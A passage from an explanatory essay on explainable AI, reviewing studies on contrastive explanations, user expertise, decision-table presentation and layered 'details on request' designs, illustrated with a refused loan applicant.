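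Someone contesting a decision needs to know which facts counted and what would have changed the result. In Lage's experiments, people were generally slowest on questions about such changes, and got them wrong more often than questions that asked for a prediction. The lender should therefore tell the applicant that collateral would have been enough, because it is risky to give her the rules and leave her to work that out. Explanations of this kind may also help people assign responsibility. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites an experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which tested contrastive explanations (why the car did one thing and not another). These improved people's understanding no more than ordinary explanations did, but made them better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

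Expertise affects how useful an explanation is to people, but it doesn't protect them from misreading it. Rezaeian and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues showing that the value of an explanation depends largely on how well its users know the subject. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted two popular explanation tools, one of them SHAP, too much and misused them.

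Presentation can matter as much as content. Lage and colleagues cite a credit-scoring study by Huysmans and colleagues, in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with other forms of model. A table with one row for each of the 16 kinds of applicant is longer than the loan formula, but many applicants would probably find their result faster in it.

### Details on request

Many designers hope to avoid choosing between short and full explanations by offering a short one first and the details on request. Kulesza's and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's teams both suggest this, but neither tested it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends it partly because users said they would rather be guided than see everything at once. In the same research, however, some users felt more confident after a short, confident explanation even though they didn't fully understand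 the system.

Few studies directly test whether people understand a model better when they are told more. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes a summary that users can expand to see which passages mattered and then a ranking of features, but leaves testing its effect on understanding to a later stage. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) makes a related comparison between giving people three explanations one after another and giving them all three together. However, it had only ten people in each group and was designed to measure usability and satisfaction, not understanding.

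Kulesza's study offers some indirect evidence, because participants could choose which sheets of paper to look at. Those with the one-feature tree consulted the sheet about the current song during 6.3 songs on average, but looked at the flow chart of the whole process only 1.4 times. Yet the flow chart was the most useful sheet for learning how the system worked. Half of those who used it described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet.

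So people may not ask for the details that would help them most, especially if the short explanation already feels complete. An explanation should therefore start with what the person needs for their task. The refused applicant should first see the facts the lender recorded about her and both changes that would have gotten her the loan. The formula can go behind a link, where her adviser could use it to check the rest.
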